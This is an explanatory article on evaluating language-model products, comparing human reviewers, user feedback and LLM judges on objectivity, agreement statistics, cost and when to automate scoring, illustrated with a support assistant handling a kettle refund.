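# Human and automated evaluation of language model outputs: costs, objectivity and when to switch

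## Three ways of scoring an output, and how they are compared

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. To evaluate a system built on one, a team runs it on a set of inputs and scores the outputs. An output may be an answer, a document, a piece of code, or the record of an agent's work. An agent is a system that also acts through other software, for instance by issuing a refund. The team uses the scores to decide whether a new version is good enough to release, whether a change of model or instructions helped, or whether a product already in use has got worse. The scores can come from people the team asks to judge, from the product's users, or from software, often another language model. The usual argument for software is that it works faster, handles more outputs and scores more objectively than people do.

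For example, a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a kettle she bought five weeks ago has stopped working, and asks for her money back. The shop refunds purchases within 30 days and replaces faulty goods within a year, so a good answer turns down the refund and offers a new kettle. The assistant can apologise first or last, explain the policy in one sentence or four, and ask for the order number now or later. A program that compared each answer word for word with one stored reference answer would therefore reject nearly all of the good ones. Comparing the wording more loosely doesn't solve the problem, because an answer that wrongly promises refunds "within 90 days" can differ from a correct one by a single digit.

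Code can check the results of some parts of a task. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches an evaluation of an agent handling a refund request. Code checks that the ticket was resolved, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund did not exceed $100. A language model scores whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up, which code cannot easily check.

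A team has to define "pass" before it scores anything. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) separate four decisions that teams tend to treat as one. The construct is the quality of interest, say "resolves the complaint correctly under shop policy". The measurement is the way of observing it, such as a reviewer's verdict. The metric turns observations into a number, here the share of answers that pass, and the criterion sets the number that counts as good enough, perhaps 90%. The choice of construct can determine whether an answer passes. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) also works with a support assistant and distinguishes whether the reply resolves the ticket correctly under policy from whether the customer's problem is over, with no hand-off to a person and no further contact within seven days. If the kettle customer gets a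 correct refusal and writes again the next morning, the answer passes under the first definition but fails under the second.

### Reviewers, users and software

In a human review, people score outputs against written criteria, called a rubric. The reviewers may be experts, such as an experienced support manager, or crowd workers, who are paid for small online tasks. They can understand unanticipated answers and spot faults that the rubric's author never thought of, so teams usually check other scoring methods against human verdicts. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and two of them may disagree about the same answer.

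User feedback consists of the thumbs up or down, star ratings, comments and follow-up messages that people leave while using the product. Users know things that no reviewer can see, such as whether the new kettle arrived. But Anthropic describes this feedback as "sparse and self-selected", with a skew towards severe problems. Customers may also be rating the policy more than the answer. For example, someone who was correctly refused a refund may well press thumbs down. A practitioner working on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that you cannot tell from a simple up-or-down vote which of several specific failures occurred.

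An automated scorer is software that scores outputs without a person. The simplest scorers check for an exact match, run a test on a piece of code, or look in the database for the refund. The most complex is the LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score a language model's outputs. It takes in the rubric, the customer's message and the assistant's answer, and returns a pass or a fail. An LLM judge can score free text, which simple code mostly cannot, but it costs more to run, may give a different verdict on a second run and has its own biases.

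Most teams mix these methods. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed between February and May 2025, 17 collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts and 13 ran some kind of automated test, but only three used LLM judges. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of its survey respondents relied on experts, operators or end users to verify agents' outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used rule-based checks. The two groups are too different to infer a trend in the use of LLM judges from these figures, and practices have probably changed since 2025.

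### What "objective" can mean

Anthropic lists "objective" among the strengths of scoring by code, and many people would say the same of automated scoring in general. The word covers three separate properties. It can mean that a scorer gives the same output the same score each time, that the score does not depend on who does the scoring, or that the score measures the quality the team set out to measure.

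Researchers who classify texts by hand have long distinguished three properties of scores, which Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, calls stability, replicability and accuracy. Accuracy means agreement with a trusted standard. Evidence of replicability is stronger than evidence of stability, and evidence of accuracy is stronger than either, because accuracy is reduced by inconsistency, disagreement and any systematic bias that all the scorers share. Trusted standards are rare, so researchers mostly measure replicability and hope that it is enough.

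A scorer that always gives the same verdict may still be wrong. Suppose the shop's scorer passes every answer that contains the word "replacement". It will return the same verdict on any computer, whoever runs it, but it will also pass "we do not offer replacements". Such a scorer has what the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call mechanical objectivity, in which a fixed routine replaces personal discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates the limits of agreement with the early history of the thermometer. Investigators had no thermometer they knew to be accurate, so they favoured air thermometers, whose readings agreed with one another best. That gave them a reliable instrument, but not necessarily the most accurate one.

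The same thing happens with scoring code. On CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research results, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher at the company then found several faults in the test, including a scorer that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the test was repaired and the model was given a less restrictive setup, though Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed. Re-running the faulty scorer would not have exposed the problem.

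LLM judges can also be consistent but biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two answers, several times and in both orders. Two of the 21 models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.992 and 0.988 for agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect. But with these two judges, the first answer's share of wins was about 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Several stronger models came within one point of 50%, so the bias is avoidable, but a repetition test cannot detect it.

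Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose testing whether a judge is valid by checking that it keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged, and changes its verdict when a minimal edit alters that quality. In the kettle answer, moving the apology to the end is the first kind of edit, and changing 30 days to 90 is the second. Judges that averaged 0.945 on the first kind scored only 0.319 on the second.

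Two teams that run the same automated judge on the same answers will tend to agree, but this is weak evidence that the scores do not depend on the scorer, because both teams used the same one. Agreement between different models is better evidence, provided that the models do not make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between judges' errors in its measure of reliability.

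Human review needs scrutiny too. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that high agreement between reviewers can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. If the shop's rubric covers tone but not policy, two careful reviewers can both pass a friendly answer that promises the wrong refund.

### One hundred answers, scored twice

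The practical way to check a scorer is to have it and human reviewers judge the same outputs, called a human-labelled set. Suppose the shop does this for 100 answers and gets the following invented but plausible result.

| | Scorer passes | Scorer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Reviewer fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The obvious measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 80 + 5 = 85 out of 100. A scorer that passed every answer without examining any would also reach 85%, because it would match the reviewer on all 85 good answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this extreme case to show how a judge can give a perfect score whatever the true quality of the outputs.

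Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance. The formula, as James gives it, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement comes from the totals in the table. The reviewer passes 85% of answers and the scorer passes 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the answers and both fail 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, so they would agree on 78%. Kappa is the scorer's improvement over chance agreement divided by the largest possible improvement, which is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. The scorer that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

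Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* repeats a common scale that labels kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". The labels are a convention, and James notes that not all researchers accept the cut-offs. Kappa also depends heavily on how common bad answers are. If reviewers had failed half of the answers instead of 15%, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Anyone comparing kappas from different sets of outputs should therefore check the pass rates too.

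Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, raise the more basic objection that kappa calculates expected agreement from each scorer's own habits. When one scorer is systematically more lenient than the other, expected agreement falls and kappa can be too high. They prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which pools all the scorers' labels before estimating chance agreement and also works with more than two scorers or with missing scores. For this table, alpha is also 0.32, so the choice makes no practical difference.

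Neither number reveals which mistakes the scorer makes, and for a decision about release that is usually what matters. Sensitivity is the share of the answers reviewers call good that the scorer also calls good: 80 of 85, or 94%. Specificity is the share of the answers reviewers call bad that the scorer also calls bad: 5 of 15, or 33%. So the scorer is very good at recognising good answers and misses two thirds of the bad ones. Yan prefers measures of this sort for the same reason, and describes a real case with a similar profile. An early judge, the long-superseded gpt-3.5-turbo, recognised more than 95% of the summaries that were faithful to their source but caught only 30 to 60% of the unfaithful ones. (Authors who think of the task as finding defects swap the two names, so it is worth checking which class a paper treats as positive.)

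The errors carry over into the headline figure. The scorer reports a pass rate of 90% where reviewers find 85%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation:

reported pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity).

The scorer's pass rate here is 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.67, or about 0.90. The first term is the share of answers that are good and pass, and the second is the share that are bad but still pass. The pass rate is guaranteed to match the true share of good answers, 0.85, only if the scorer is perfect, though an imperfect scorer can match it by chance when its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

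The formula also implies that scorer error can hide most of a drop in quality. Suppose a bad update lowers the true pass rate from 85% to 75%, while the scorer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The reported rate falls by less than three points, from 90% to about 87%, which a busy team could easily overlook. The comparison becomes even less reliable if the update also changes how often the scorer errs, for instance because the new version's wrong answers sound more convincing. Schultzberg shows that a judge with different accuracy on the two versions can even make the worse one appear better.

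### Random error and systematic error

All of these percentages come from 100 answers, and another 100 would have given slightly different ones. This variation is called sampling error, and a confidence interval expresses its size. A 95% interval comes from a method that would produce a range containing the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For the reviewers' 85 passes out of 100, the interval runs from roughly 77% to 91%. Halving its width takes about four times as many answers.

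The textbook formula for the interval is unreliable on small samples. If 20 answers out of 20 pass, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true pass rate is certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead, and the Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. The problem is worse when failures are rare, because there are few bad answers to measure specificity on. The shop's 33% specificity was measured on only 15 bad answers, and its Wilson interval runs from about 15% to 58%, so the shop knows that its scorer misses many bad answers but has only a rough idea how many. Reporting is poor even among researchers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

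Scoring more outputs reduces random error but not systematic error. If the shop ran its scorer on 10,000 answers and the scorer behaved as before, the reported pass rate would still be 90%, with an interval from 89.4% to 90.6%. That interval is well above the 85% that reviewers would find. Schultzberg writes that additional tasks "merely make the biased estimate more precise". To estimate the scorer's errors and correct for them, the shop needs more answers that both the scorer and the reviewers have judged.

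## Costs, speed and the stages of moving to automation

Teams automate evaluation mainly to save the money and time that human scoring takes. The savings depend on who would otherwise do the scoring and how long the outputs are, so published figures vary widely.

### What one score costs

The cheapest reviewers are crowd workers who label short texts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid them about £9 an hour to check TikTok comments for hate speech, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on comments from the same collection. Experts cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to score legal documents written by a model. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave physicians and LLM judges the same nine-part rubric for summaries of patient records. *DRBench Pro* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5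 Pro to judge long research reports. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had both people and models label every step in the records of agents operating a computer.

| Study | Item scored | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Short comment | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Croxford and colleagues | Clinical summary | about 10 minutes | 22 seconds, 5 cents |
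| Yang and colleagues | Legal document | 4.7 minutes, about $16 | – |
| *DRBench Pro* | Long research report | – | 27 cents |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent record, step by step | 5 to 20 hours | 3 to 82 cents |

Labelling a comment is easier than scoring most outputs, and the price per label doesn't include the cost of discarded labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and models at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers cost 41 cents an answer, but fewer than half of their answers were kept, so each usable one cost 93 cents. Carefully recruited local students cost less per usable answer, although their nominal rate was higher.

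The $16 for a lawyer's score is an estimate of what the time was worth, since some of the lawyers worked for free. It also averages rubric scores with side-by-side comparisons of two documents. The comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, so asking for a comparison instead of a rubric score can cut the cost by more than half. Some expert work costs much more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, so a ten-minute score could cost $83.

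An LLM judge costs more when outputs are longer or there are more criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges cost between 37 cents and $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts, each on one criterion for one text. A rubric with eight criteria would therefore cost between 0.3 and 3.3 cents per answer. A small specialised model cost about one cent per 1,000 verdicts, though according to the paper's subtitle it was "wrong in the same places". Prices from 2023, when the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval benchmarks made LLM judges popular, are out of date.

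Code checks cost almost nothing to run. *MAADBench* (2026), a test of methods for spotting faults in the work of groups of agents, puts the cost of one more label at effectively zero, because its software generates each puzzle together with the correct answer. Few products can generate correct answers this way. For a support assistant, the main cost is the wages of the person who writes the checks and repairs them when the policy changes.

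Automated judges reduce the time per score by a smaller factor than the price per score. The judge in the clinical study was about 27 times faster than the physicians. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) found its judge about 15 times faster than human annotators at checking summaries of support cases. That judge also agreed more closely with an expert auditor than the annotators did on almost all measures.

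The bigger saving in waiting time comes from running many copies of a judge at once. A thousand clinical summaries would take one physician more than four working weeks and a single judge about six hours. Fifty judges running in parallel would need less than ten minutes, if the provider allows that many simultaneous requests.

Automation also lets a team evaluate more outputs. *DRBench Pro* judged 2,304 reports automatically for $629. For its human check, ten PhD-level annotators labelled only 12 reports, because each report had about 300 criteria and at least two people labelled each criterion.

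### Long agent records

When a support assistant looks up an order, checks the warranty and books a replacement, it leaves a record of every step. Such a record takes much longer to read than a reply. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each record of agents doing industrial tasks. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that an LLM judge had flagged, which took about 20 minutes for a simulated customer-service record and 30 for one involving data-analysis code. *MAADBench* estimates the cost of two older datasets at an assumed $20 an hour. One used three experts and comes to about $9.20 a record, while the other had five people go through each record and comes to $38.

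The 5 to 20 hours in *OSWorld-Pro* reflect more detailed labelling. Wang and colleagues split each task into about nine subgoals. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was achievable, whether the step made progress and whether it finished the job. An average record had 55 steps, each with a screenshot, and the 305 tasks took more than 5,000 hours of work. A team that only needs to know whether the replacement kettle was ordered has no reason to pay for labels this detailed.

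Long records are also expensive for models to judge, though the cost varies widely. *AgentHER* (2026) used language models to judge and relabel 3,000 agent records for less than $3 in total. *MAADBench* cites an average of $1.80 a record for a judge built on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with some records costing more than $4.

Wang and colleagues first asked their judge about every subgoal at every step, which multiplied the requests. They later sent the whole record at once, about 145,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests with so many screenshots. With maximum reasoning, the middle-sized model cost ten times as much as the smallest and raised the step-by-step score from 75.7 to 80.9 out of 100. The largest cost 1.6 times as much as the middle one and scored 82.0, compared with 95.4 for people.

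The best judge was nearly as good as people at telling which subgoals the agent had completed, with 94.1% right against 95.6%, but much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, scoring 61.9 against 91.6. A team evaluating agent records might therefore automate checks for completed subgoals well before checks for impossible ones.

### Set-up, upkeep and the break-even point

Prices per score don't include the work of building and maintaining the scorer. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025), who have taught evaluation to more than 700 engineers and product managers, estimate that an LLM judge needs at least 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and subject experts. A simple code check needs hardly any of this, so they advise saving LLM judges for failures that persist after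 the obvious fixes. Anthropic found that it needed dedicated teams to own its evaluation infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tests.

A team can estimate when the investment pays off. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose set-up costs $6,000, which would buy 40 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour and 500 human-scored outputs. A human score costs $4, or eight minutes at $30 an hour. An automated score costs 2 cents, and reviewers go on auditing 2% of outputs. The formula is

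break-even volume = set-up cost / (human price − automated price − audit share × human price).

That gives 6,000 / (4 − 0.02 − 0.08) = 6,000 / 3.90, or about 1,540 outputs.

Break-even here depends far more on the price of the human score than on the price of the automated one. With the most expensive judge in *OSWorld-Pro*, at 82 cents a score, break-even would move only to about 1,940 outputs. If the scorer replaces lawyers at $16 a score, it pays for itself after about 380 outputs, but if it replaces crowd workers at 8.3 cents, that takes nearly 98,000.

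Maintenance can more than double the time it takes to recover the $6,000. A team that scores 200 outputs a month would recover it in just under eight months if the scorer needed no maintenance. If maintenance cost $500 a month, the same team would need more than 21 months, and by then the product may well have changed enough to need a new scorer.

The formula also assumes that people would otherwise score all these outputs, which is often unrealistic. A team that used to pay $400 for 100 human scores per release might instead score 10,000 outputs automatically, which costs $1,000 with the 2% audit. The team spends more than before, but it now scores enough answers about, for instance, damaged parcels or foreign orders to give each group its own pass rate.

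### Many cheap scores or a few good ones

In a 2025 version of its developer documentation, Anthropic prefers many automatically graded questions with "slightly lower signal" to fewer questions graded by hand, and advises developers to avoid human grading "if possible".

The shop's scorer hid most of the drop in quality after the bad update. To detect that drop as reliably as reviewers could, the shop would have to score eight or nine times as many answers, but at 2 cents each instead of $4, this would still cost less than a twentieth as much. Even a poor scorer can therefore be good value for comparing two versions, provided that it makes the same errors on both.

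Scoring more outputs cannot correct a scorer's systematic errors, though. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluating agents is more careful about this than the documentation. It recommends code where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people to check the judges. The guide is worth reading for any team that follows the documentation.

### Reading outputs first, and why criteria change

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began without formal evaluations. According to the guide, Anthropic quickly improved it using feedback from employees and outside users. The company later added automated evaluations, first for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and then for harder ones such as over-engineering, which means writing more elaborate code than a task needs.

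Husain and Shankar also start with human review. After every significant change, they recommend that someone who knows the users spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs. For a fuller analysis, the expert writes free-form notes on what went wrong, groups them into types of failure and counts them. The expert reviews at least 100 outputs and continues until new ones stop revealing new types of failure. The team can then fix whatever is easy to fix before moving on to automated scoring. For example, if the assistant rambles because nobody told it to be brief, the team can add that instruction instead of building a scorer.

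An LLM cannot take over this reading, because the expert doesn't yet know exactly what she wants. Husain and Shankar cite *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 paper by Shankar and colleagues. It describes criteria drift, in which reviewers need criteria to judge outputs but revise them as they go.

Suppose the shop's support manager starts with one criterion, that the answer must follow the refund policy. After thirty answers, she notices that some correct refusals don't tell the customer how to send the kettle back, and decides that these should fail. She then has to recheck the answers she has already judged. If she had built an LLM judge on the first morning, it would have applied the old criterion to every answer.

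### From a small test set to a written rubric

The next step is to turn the failures into tests. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. A small set is enough early on because early changes tend to have large effects. If 24 of 30 answers pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 63% to 90%, so a set of this size can detect a large drop but not a change of a few points.

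The test set should include cases where the model should not do the thing being tested. When Anthropic built tests of web search for its chatbot, it needed questions that call for a search, such as today's weather, and others that don't, such as who founded Apple. If the tests had included only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have got a perfect score.

Anthropic disagrees with Husain and Shankar about whether to write tests for a feature before it works. Anthropic recommends it, partly because writing the test forces a team to decide what success means. Husain and Shankar generally advise against it because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, but they make an exception for firm rules, such as never mentioning a competitor. Many ordinary business rules fit this exception. The shop can't predict which kinds of apology will annoy people, but it already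 knows its 30-day limit and can write that check before the assistant answers any customers.

The test set is ready when two experts, working separately, reach the same verdict on each task and the team has at least one passing answer to each. A task that no version passes is more likely to be broken than hard.

By now the team has enough examples to write the rubric down. Husain and Shankar recommend defining pass and fail, with examples of each, rather than using a scale from 1 to 5. Reviewers using a scale disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and tend to choose a middle score when they are unsure. Once the rubric is written, several reviewers score the same outputs separately, discuss where they differed and revise the wording. The rubric has settled when they can score a new batch of outputs without revising it and they agree closely enough (the next section explains how to measure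 agreement). If people can't apply the rubric consistently, the team has no sound standard for testing an LLM judge.

### Running the scorer beside the reviewers

For a while the team pays for both human review and automated scoring. Reviewers still decide what passes, while the scorer scores the same outputs without affecting the decision. The reviewers should not see the scorer's verdicts, because those verdicts can sway their own. *Beyond Final Answers* kept its human reviewer from seeing the LLM judge's assessment for this reason. People who check the errors a judge has flagged, as in *Counsel*, do a different kind of useful work, but they can easily overlook errors the judge did not flag.

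Husain and Shankar advise starting with the most capable model available and looking for a cheaper one only after the judge agrees well with people. This is sensible because the automated price has little effect on the break-even point. They also insist that a person check every label used to test the judge, even if a model helped to produce it.

The scorer can take over when it meets the team's limits in scoring outputs that nobody used to build it. The team should set those limits before it sees the results. A later section describes the statistical test. The shop's scorer would not pass, because it misses too many bad answers.

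### Letting the scorer decide

Anthropic's guide reports that Descript, which makes an agent for editing video, moved from manual grading to LLM judges, with criteria written by the product team and periodic checks by people. Descript now runs one set of tests for overall quality and another to catch things that have stopped working.

A company can also automate some release decisions before others. AWS's *Evaluating quality and reliability in generated outputs* suggests that automated scores alone could clear minor releases, while major ones might still need full or partial human evaluation. Elsewhere, the same guidance recommends a human check before every promotion to the next stage, so its advice is not fully consistent. Splitting releases by size seems more practical for a team that ships every day, as long as the team is honest about which releases are minor. A new underlying model,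 for example, can change every answer even if the product's code stays the same.

During this stage, reviewers audit a sample of the scorer's verdicts. The 2% in the break-even example is a placeholder, and the right sample size depends on how precisely the team needs to measure the scorer's errors. The team can let the scorer run on every change once audit results have stayed within the agreed limits for several releases and the team has decided under what conditions people would take over scoring again.

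At that point the scorer becomes part of the normal software process, and the tests run before any change to the instructions, code or model goes live. Anthropic recommends a pass rate close to 100% on tests of things the system should already do, so that any drop is easy to notice. Developers can add harder tests to this set as the system becomes able to pass them.

If an LLM judge costs 2 cents per test, running 500 tests costs $10, and a team that makes 40 changes a day would spend $400 daily to test each one. Code checks are therefore the natural choice for every change, with the LLM judge perhaps running once a night.

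Anthropic says that teams with automated evaluations can adopt a new model in days, while those without them face weeks of testing. It gives no data for this, and it sells new models, but it is believable that automation saves time. Starting late can still work. Bolt, which makes an agent for building apps, already had many users when it began building evaluations, and it had a working system in three months.

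People still read outputs at this stage. Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 fresh outputs every two to four weeks and, in between, 10 to 20 a week chosen from unusually long conversations and other outliers. This is how people find new kinds of failure, since a scorer checks only for the kinds it was built to detect.

### A schedule for loosening review: the Utah pilot

A team can also reduce human review without an automated scorer. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The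 Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and states that the permission is not an endorsement.

Physicians do all the scoring at every stage, but the stages differ in when physicians review cases and what share they review. Moving from approval to later review is the bigger step for patients, because a mistake can then reach them before a physician sees it.

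If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of the 95% interval). After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.8%. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm an error could do, and a mild skin cream is a low-risk place to start. A team that adopts this schedule should set a maximum number of errors for each stage, because reaching the 100th case doesn't by itself show that the error rate is low.

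### Tasks that should stay with people for now

Some tasks have too little volume to justify automation. A law firm that reviews 20 model-written memos a month, at $16 a score, would save about $313 a month on scoring by automating, but it would spend $500 a month on upkeep and never recover its investment. It would do better to spend the money on a second reviewer.

Teams should also wait to automate evaluation while a product's criteria are still changing. Each change to the rubric makes some of the old human verdicts obsolete, and replacing the 500 human-scored outputs in the break-even example costs $2,000. A new product may go through several such changes in its first few months.

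Deciding whether to automate is harder when the stakes are high, because the break-even formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the shop used its scorer to hold back bad answers before customers saw them. Ten in every hundred answers would be bad and still get through. Automation saves $3.90 an answer, or $390 per hundred, so the shop loses money if those ten mistakes cost more than $39 each on average. For medical or legal advice, a missed answer can cost thousands of times more. AWS says LLM judges are less reliable for safety-critical and highly subjective tasks, and recommends that people verify their verdicts before any critical decision.

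Teams are most tempted to automate grading when it requires expensive experts. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, each comparison of finished work took an expert more than an hour. The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. *GDPval* still calls the grader experimental and bases its headline results on the experts' judgments. Teams in this position can often automate part of the grading. Code can check that a refund stays under the limit or that a contract names the right parties, so experts can spend their time on questions that need their judgment.

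## Running a human review, and how far reviewers agree

Expert judgment is worth its price only if other qualified people would reach much the same verdicts.

### Choosing reviewers and outputs

Whether to use experts or lay reviewers depends on what a reviewer has to know. James reports that non-experts can be reliable on general tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, if the team combines several people's labels. Legal and medical material usually needs specialists, and even they disagree. Experts with similar backgrounds may also agree because they share a blind spot. The shop's support managers know the refund policy so well that they may not notice when an answer would confuse someone who has never read the policy. The shop could ask managers to score answers for accuracy on policy and customers to score them for clarity.

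*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 284 research papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. Of the papers that described their reviewers, half used subject experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors. Authors know the material well, but they want their system to win, as does a product team that scores its own assistant. Reviewers should therefore not know which system wrote an output. To hide this, the team removes names and telltale formatting and shuffles the outputs.

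To estimate a pass rate, the team needs a random sample of outputs, large enough to reveal the change it cares about. Statisticians work out the size beforehand with a power analysis. None of the 284 papers used one. Their samples ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 75%, the shop would need about 250 answers from each version. With 170 from each, the chance is about 64%, and detecting a five-point drop would take about 900. (These figures assume different questions for each version. Using the same questions for both usually needs fewer.)

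A random sample contains few examples of rare faults, so Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) chose their sample deliberately in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, which compares models that turn tables and other data into prose. Guided by an LLM judge's verdicts, they picked 12 inputs from each of five subject areas, aiming for three examples of each of four types of fault. A sample like this shows whether reviewers recognise each fault, but it can't be used to estimate the share of faulty outputs in normal use. It can also miss faults that the judge overlooked. The shop should keep a targeted sample separate from its random one.

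### Choosing what reviewers record

Researchers have no standard format for collecting reviewers' judgments. Of the papers Mei and colleagues read, 26% used yes-or-no questions, 22% used side-by-side comparisons, 22% used ratings on a Likert scale (such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and 21% used numeric scores.

Pass-or-fail judgments give a rate that the team can compare directly with its baseline. A scale distinguishes a slightly clumsy answer from a terrible one, but it leads to the disagreements over 3 and 4 that Husain and Shankar warn about. Comparing two outputs is quick and suits a choice between two versions of the assistant. It can't establish that a version is good enough to release, because the better of two answers may still be bad. In these comparisons, the team should vary which version appears on the left.

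Song and colleagues had reviewers mark the words at fault in each output and assign each fault a type. This is slow, but developers can see exactly what to fix.

Whatever the format, each question should cover one criterion. A reviewer asked whether an answer is "accurate and polite" can't properly judge one that is accurate but rude. For the shop, separate pass-or-fail verdicts on policy, clarity and tone would be enough for most releases, and side-by-side comparisons could be used to choose between two sets of instructions.

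New reviewers need practice too. Mei and colleagues trained theirs for three weeks. Everyone scored the same ten papers, discussed the differences one-on-one with the lead researchers, and then scored five more. They had 37 questions to answer about each paper, many of them fiddly. A support team with three criteria could probably train its reviewers the same way in an afternoon.

### More outputs, or more reviewers for each

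Suppose the shop can pay for 600 scores. It could have 600 answers scored once, or 200 answers scored by three people each. If it only wants the average pass rate, a simple model shows what matters:

variance of the pass rate = output variance / N + scoring noise / (N × K) + reviewer variance / R.

Here N is the number of outputs, K the number of reviewers per output, and R the total number of reviewers. Output variance comes from real differences in quality, scoring noise from one-off slips, and reviewer variance from some people being stricter than others. The budget fixes N × K, so the scoring noise term doesn't change. The output variance term is smallest when K is 1, which favours scoring more outputs once each.

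With a pass rate of 85% and chance-corrected agreement of 0.6, scoring 600 answers once each gives a margin of error of about 2.9 points, while scoring 200 answers three times each gives 4.2 points. These margins leave out differences in how strict reviewers are. If there are three reviewers and their personal pass rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, the margins grow to 6.3 and 7.1 points. Spreading the 600 single scores over ten reviewers reduces the margin to 4.2 points, so the number of reviewers matters more here than whether each answer is scored once or three times. When the same reviewers score two versions, most of the effect of their strictness cancels out of the comparison.

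Having several reviewers judge each output is more useful when the individual verdicts matter, as in a human-labelled set. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three is right about 97% of the time. The improvement is much smaller when reviewers share a misconception.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the trade-off on real ratings. One collection held 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. Another held more than 100,000 social media comments, rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The researchers repeatedly drew items and raters at random and simulated two systems, one whose ratings came from the human pool and one with 30% of its ratings scrambled. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would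 let a significance test tell the two apart.

The best split depended on the data and the measure. When only the majority verdict on each item counted, one rater per item was best for the comments, but 40 were best for the conversations. When the measure compared the average spread of ratings, the best numbers were 20 for the comments and 100 for the conversations. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers had generally favoured more raters per item. Few teams could afford 40 people per output, though. Safety and toxicity are also contentious, and the case for many raters is much weaker for a question such as whether an answer states the refund period correctly.

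In any review, a strict reviewer who scores 100 outputs affects all 100 scores, but analysts often treat each score as if it came from a different person. On the toxicity data, 500 ratings seemed to be enough for the majority-verdict measure when the analysis ignored this, but 2,500 were needed when it accounted for reviewers rating in batches. A team should therefore store an anonymous reviewer number with every score.

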